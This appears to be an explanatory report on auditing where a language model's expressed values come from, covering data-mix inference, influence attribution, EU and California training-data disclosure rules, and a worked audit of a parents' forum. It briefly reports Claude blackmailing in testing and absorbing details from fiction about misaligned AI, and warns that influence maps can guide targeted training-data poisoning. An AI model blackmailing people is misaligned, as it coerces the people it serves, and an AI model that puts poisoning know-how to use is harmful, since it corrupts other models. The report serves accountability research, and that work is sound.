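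Suppose that for every 1,000 pairs of characters, "th" occurs 12 times in prose and twice in code, while a semicolon followed by a line break occurs 10 times in code and never in prose. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, and c is the share of code in the sample, then

12(1 − c) + 2c ≥ 10c

so c is at most 0.6. Each further merge adds more conditions of this kind, and Hayase and colleagues look for the shares that come closest to satisfying all of them.

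In tests with known mixes, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for five languages, but more than 1 point for five mostly English kinds of source, such as books and web pages. English texts share most of their common letter pairs, and two English-language forums would share nearly all of them.

The text used to train a tokenizer may also differ from the model's training data. For the original LLaMA, Hayase and colleagues estimate that the tokenizer's sample was 23 per cent books and 11 per cent web text, while Meta reported training the model on 4.5 per cent books and 82 per cent web text. OLMo reused a tokenizer that other developers had built on The Pile, so the tokenizer's merges contain no information about OLMo's own data.

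### Subreddits and forums

Researchers don't yet seem to have matched a model's ordinary answers to the particular subreddits or forums they came from. Several studies compare models with online communities, but for other purposes.

*Handle with CARE* (2026) compares reactions simulated by Gemini models with real reactions in 207 subreddits. The simulations came much closer to a community's typical attitudes when the prompt described the community. The models have evidently learned something about how people react in many different communities. But if a model can imitate a parents' forum and a gun owners' forum equally well, that ability doesn't show which of them influenced the opinions it gives by default.

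*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compares posts by AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, with posts in five Reddit communities on the same subjects. A classifier could tell the two sites apart 95.2 per cent of the time. The difference was smaller in discussions of philosophy and consciousness than in a community where people share personal troubles. The paper attributes this to the abstract, analytical language that philosophy and consciousness call for, which is close to the agents' usual style. An investigator relying only on resemblance might conclude that the agents learned their style from philosophy forums.

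Some communities would be much easier to trace than others. *The Language of Approval* (2025) predicted which posts readers would like in 100 subreddits. For some subreddits, a model trained only on that subreddit's posts did better than one trained on posts from all 100, and the language of these communities was on average about 50 per cent further from the Reddit average. A forum with its own vocabulary might leave a recognisable trace in a model's output, but one whose members write like everyone else on Reddit would not, even if the model had learned just as much from it.

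Members of a community may also write differently in different places. *Among Us* (2025) studied people from conspiracy communities who also post on mainstream subreddits. Classifiers could often distinguish these people from other users, but the results suggest that they adapt their language to each subreddit. If people running a campaign adapted their language to dozens of sites, a classifier trained on their home forum could miss most of what they wrote.

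A forum with a distinctive style may have no shared opinion. Parents who argue for and against public childcare on the same forum use the same abbreviations and jokes. If an assistant picked these up, a classifier could correctly match it to the forum, but the match would be equally close whichever side, if either, had shaped the assistant's expressed views.

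## What an audit of value provenance could show

A value-provenance audit is an examination meant to establish where a model's expressed values came from. Suppose an assistant supports public childcare, and an auditor suspects a parents' forum. The auditor could try to certify any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- The forum's text was in the training data.
- It made up a certain share of that data.
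- It ranks above rival sources when an attribution method scores documents for their influence on the assistant's support for public childcare.
- Removing it from the training data would change that support.

A stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. An attribution method can score text that wasn't in the model's training data, so a high rank doesn't prove that the text was there. A forum could also make up a large share of the data without ranking high. Matlin and colleagues add that removing text, changing its weight and replacing it are different changes, and that an estimate for one doesn't justify a claim about another. Influence functions estimate the effect of a small change in weight, so they only weakly support a claim about removal.

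### What access each claim needs

| Claim | Access it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The text was in the training data | The corpus | Whether the text affected the model |
| It made up a certain share | The corpus, and a record of how often training repeated each document | Whether a small share had a large effect |
| It ranks high in attribution | The model's weights (its trained parameters) and the corpus | Whether the value would change without it |
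| Removing it changes the value | The corpus, the training recipe and the computing power to retrain | Whether a larger model would change in the same way |

An auditor who has only the assistant's answers can measure its values but can rarely establish where they came from. If the assistant reproduces a long, unusual post word for word, the post was almost certainly in the training data, though perhaps as a copy on another site. But the assistant never reproduces most of the posts it trained on. Answers can also be used to estimate the mix of sources in the training data, but these estimates are too coarse to identify a single forum.

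With the weights, the auditor can also calculate the model's loss on the forum's posts. Membership inference uses measurements like this to judge whether a text was in the training data. If the loss is lower on posts written before the training data ends than on similar posts written afterwards, the model may have trained on the earlier ones. But the difference could also come from changes in subjects and vocabulary over time, and a model can predict familiar arguments well without having trained on a particular post. The weights also let the auditor fine-tune the model on the forum's text. This tests whether the text can strengthen the value, but not whether the model would have acquired the value without it.

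Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested what an auditor can do with access to the training data but not the model's weights. The auditor trains a stand-in model on the same data and computes influence scores on it. To check the scores, the researchers retrained the target model on 50 random subsets of the data and calculated the linear datamodeling score.

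The method worked when the stand-in had the same kind of architecture as the target. With GPT-2 as the target, a stand-in of the same size scored 0.169, one with two-thirds of the parameters scored 0.165, and one with 3 per cent scored 0.104. The test of mismatched architectures used an image classifier as the target. A stand-in with the same architecture scored 0.32, while one with a different architecture scored 0.10, despite having more than twice as many parameters.

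Zhang and colleagues found that training the GPT-2 stand-in to imitate the target's outputs didn't improve its score, which was 0.167 with this training and 0.169 without it. In a separate test, influence scores from a GPT-2 that had not yet trained on the dataset were slightly better (0.182) than those from a copy that had (0.161). An auditor therefore can't use a high influence score as evidence that a model has seen a text.

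These experiments used fewer than 5,000 training passages for GPT-2, and all assumed the auditor has the complete training set. Attribution needs documents to score, so Zhang and colleagues leave out models whose training data is secret, as it usually is for commercial assistants.

### What outsiders know about closed models

Outsiders studying a closed model have only its answers, what the developer discloses and an occasional leak to work from. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's description of the training data for Claude Opus 4: public web pages up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had opted in, and text that Anthropic generated itself. The public web pages could include the parents' forum or almost any other website.

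Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked spreadsheet, reportedly made by the data-labelling company Surge AI, that listed sites for contractors to use or avoid while helping to fine-tune Claude. A list like this shows which sources the contractors were supposed to trust, but not whether text from those sites entered the training data or changed any of Claude's values.

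An outsider can also run the full set of experiments on an open-corpus model and argue that a closed model probably learned in the same way. This argument is reasonable for broad effects, such as web text producing a liberal lean. It is much weaker for the influence of a single forum, because outsiders don't know whether the closed model trained on that forum or what post-training changed.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

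The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. It covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, and asks for

- the size of the text data, in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion
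- the name of every public dataset that supplies more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type
- the top 10 per cent of the domains that the developer crawled, by amount of content (smaller companies may list fewer)
- the names of any publicly available models that generated training data.

The European Commission doesn't require the exact mix of sources. Developers only have to state whether they licensed data commercially and of what type.

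The obligation has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers three weeks later. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

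Compliance has been slow and incomplete. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. By 7 August there were 39, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab. The lab found that no developer had named the websites it crawled. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80 summaries and lists 46 models that the lab thinks still need one. Pleias, a small developer, gets an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, while GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

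OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one dataset, Common Crawl. Where the template asks for domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of site, including technical repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". That last phrase is the closest the document comes to naming a community. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) begins its answer with much the same categories. The two documents don't contain enough information to explain why GPT's default answers lean liberal and Grok's don't.

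California has a similar law, AB 2013, which requires high-level summaries of datasets but not a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). xAI is challenging the law, and on 18 November 2026 it asked a federal appeals court to block enforcement against the company while the case continues. The court had not ruled by 28 November.

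### What a list of domains could support

If a developer did publish the full list and the parents' forum was on it, that would be good evidence that the developer had trained on some of the forum's text. This works only because the forum has its own domain. If the parents met on a subreddit, it would appear on the list only as "reddit.com".

If the forum wasn't on the list, the auditor would learn almost nothing. The list leaves out the smaller 90 per cent of domains. It also covers only pages the developer crawled itself, because developers report Common Crawl as a public dataset without listing its domains. For a model like Olmo 3, which got most of its pretraining text from Common Crawl, even a complete summary in this format would leave out the websites behind most of the data. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular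 domain, but this is voluntary.

A plain list of domains can't show how much of the crawled text came from a particular forum. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* describes the organisation's earlier proposal for a weighted list of the top 5 per cent of domains or 100,000 domains, separately for text, images and video. The weights would show each listed domain's share of the crawled text, but not how often training repeated that text.

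A list of domains, however detailed, could not support a claim about attribution or removal, because it contains no information about how the model behaves. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) suggests that complete lists from different developers would be nearly identical, since developers all train on whatever public text they can get. If so, the lists would show what the models have in common but would not explain why their values differ.

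Those differences may come from choices that developers don't have to disclose. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the laws don't reveal the practices and reasoning that shape AI systems. The Commission's template covers how developers removed illegal content but explicitly excludes data selection meant to improve the model. That exclusion would apply to Ai2's quality filter, which uses examples from r/explainlikeimfive.

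### Fictional AIs in Claude Opus 4

Developers have the corpus, the weights and the means to retrain, so they can investigate all four claims. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a report on how the model behaved in testing), Anthropic described the model absorbing details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

Invented details are unusually easy to trace. If a model mentions a company that exists only in one set of stories, it almost certainly learned the name from those stories or from something written about them, and the developer can search the training corpus to confirm it. A match shows that the stories were in the corpus and affected the model's output. It doesn't show that they changed the model's values, because a model can repeat a name from a story without adopting the characters' goals.

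To test the stories' effect on values, a developer would have to train another model without them. In the nearest published experiment, Tice and colleagues removed writing about AI from pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues made Claude blackmail less often by training it on documents about its constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, but that doesn't show that older fiction caused the blackmail.

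Arguments for public childcare contain no invented names, so they give an auditor no such clue.

### An audit of the parents' forum

Suppose the auditor has a model of about 7 billion parameters and an open corpus that records each page's URL. The auditor finds the forum's pages by URL, searches for copies on other sites and records the forum's share of the text, which settles the claims about presence and share. The forum supplies only 0.05 per cent of the tokens but a fifth of the writing on childcare, so an effect is at least plausible.

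Before going further, the auditor publishes a plan. The value to trace is the weight the assistant gives to an equal start for children. The auditor will measure it with 200 questions, each with two answers in similar vocabulary, one putting an equal start first and the other putting something else first, such as the cost to taxpayers. Half of the questions are about childcare, and half are about school meals, university fees and other subjects where the same value should matter. No question reveals the asker's politics. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the equal-start answer the higher probability.

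The plan lists newspapers, Wikipedia, other parents' forums and the developer's fine-tuning examples as rival sources. As a control, the auditor selects childcare threads from the other forums, with the same total length and similar dates. These threads match the forum's in subject and format but not in opinion, because its opinions are part of what may have influenced the model.

To test the attribution claim, the auditor uses two different kinds of method, EK-FAC and a comparison of text embeddings, with queries separate from the 200 test questions. Schoenegger and Roth found that shared words and quirks of prompt format partly explain when different kinds of method agree, so the auditor repeats both searches with reworded queries. Each method ranks 10,000 posts from the forum together with 10,000 control posts. If the order were random, about 500 of the top 1,000 posts would come from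 the forum. The plan requires at least 550 under each method.

Suppose the forum gets 640 places with EK-FAC and 510 with embeddings. The attribution claim then fails under the plan's rule, although an auditor who had run only EK-FAC would have reported success.

The auditor retrains even if the ranking is disappointing, because the ranking could be wrong. The retraining uses three versions of the training data: the full corpus, the corpus without the forum and its copies, and the corpus without the control threads. The auditor replaces the removed text with random web text and gives every model the same post-training. The plan also limits side effects, because if removing the forum made the model worse at everything, a change in its values could be a result of that general decline. The example protocol by Matlin and colleagues, designed for choosing pretraining data, allows accuracy on unrelated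 tests to drop by about half a percentage point.

The plan treats 2 points as the smallest change that matters:

- The result is positive if the score falls by at least 2 points and the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero.
- It is negative if the whole interval lies below 2 points.
- Anything else is inconclusive.

This rule determines how many models the auditor has to train. Suppose scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. With three runs of each version, the interval around a difference is about ±2.3 points, so the audit would typically be inconclusive if the forum had no effect. Six runs of each version narrow the interval to ±1.3, which is enough for a clear negative. Training the 18 models would cost about $900,000 if each run cost as much as Tice and colleagues' runs.

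| Version | Average score | Fall from the full corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 62 | – |
| Without the forum | 58 | 4 (2.7 to 5.3) |
| Without the control threads | 59 | 3 (1.7 to 4.3) |

These results let the auditor certify that removing the forum changes the value. But removing other people's threads on childcare changes it nearly as much. The extra effect of the forum is 1 point, with an interval from −0.3 to 2.3, so the auditor can't tell whether this community mattered more than other parents writing about the same subject.

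If neither removal had lowered the score, the auditor would still have to train a version with both sets of threads removed, because either set alone might be enough to keep the score the same.

### Misuse and safeguards

Four attribution methods and five wordings of the query give an auditor who wants to blame the forum 20 analyses to choose from. If each has a 5 per cent chance of implicating an innocent source and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Publishing the plan in advance prevents the auditor from quietly choosing an analysis that implicates the forum, but a developer could still run all 20 in private first and then commission an audit with the method that gave the convenient answer.

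A developer can also influence what the public hears. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish. An auditor of a closed model depends on the developer for the weights and the corpus, so a published plan is of little use unless the contract also guarantees publication of the results.

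Without same-topic controls, an audit can mistake the effect of a community's subject for the effect of the community itself. In the example, an auditor who skipped the control threads would have reported a 4-point effect from the forum, when about 3 of those points could have come from any similar writing on childcare. Controls aren't always available. If one forum has nearly all the public writing on a rare illness, no other text can serve as a match, and an auditor can't separate the effect of the community from that of the subject.

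Audits can also expose individuals. A list of the most influential posts might include one in which a mother describes her debts, and anyone could find her username by searching for a sentence from it. Publishing only group figures, as Matlin and colleagues did, protects the members of a large forum much better than it protects a circle of twenty Wikipedia editors, where a result for the group is nearly a result for each person. Withholding individual results also prevents outsiders from checking the scores. Giving a few independent reviewers confidential access would help, although everyone else would have to trust them.

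Audit results that help communities also help people who write text to influence models through their training data, as the animal-welfare campaign on Wikipedia did. Matlin and colleagues warn that maps of influential sources can guide targeted poisoning, which is planting text to change a model's behaviour. Payments tied to influence scores would create a similar incentive to tailor text to the scores. If the scoring method overrated very short texts, a forum could earn more by posting slogans than by discussing childcare properly.

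An auditor could keep the ranking of sites secret, but the forum's members need that ranking to contest a finding against them. Matlin and colleagues propose testing every change to the training data for unwanted effects on safety and other abilities. Such tests could detect a campaign that makes a model dangerous or less capable, but would probably miss one that makes it slightly more favourable to a policy, unless someone had measured the model's views on that policy beforehand.
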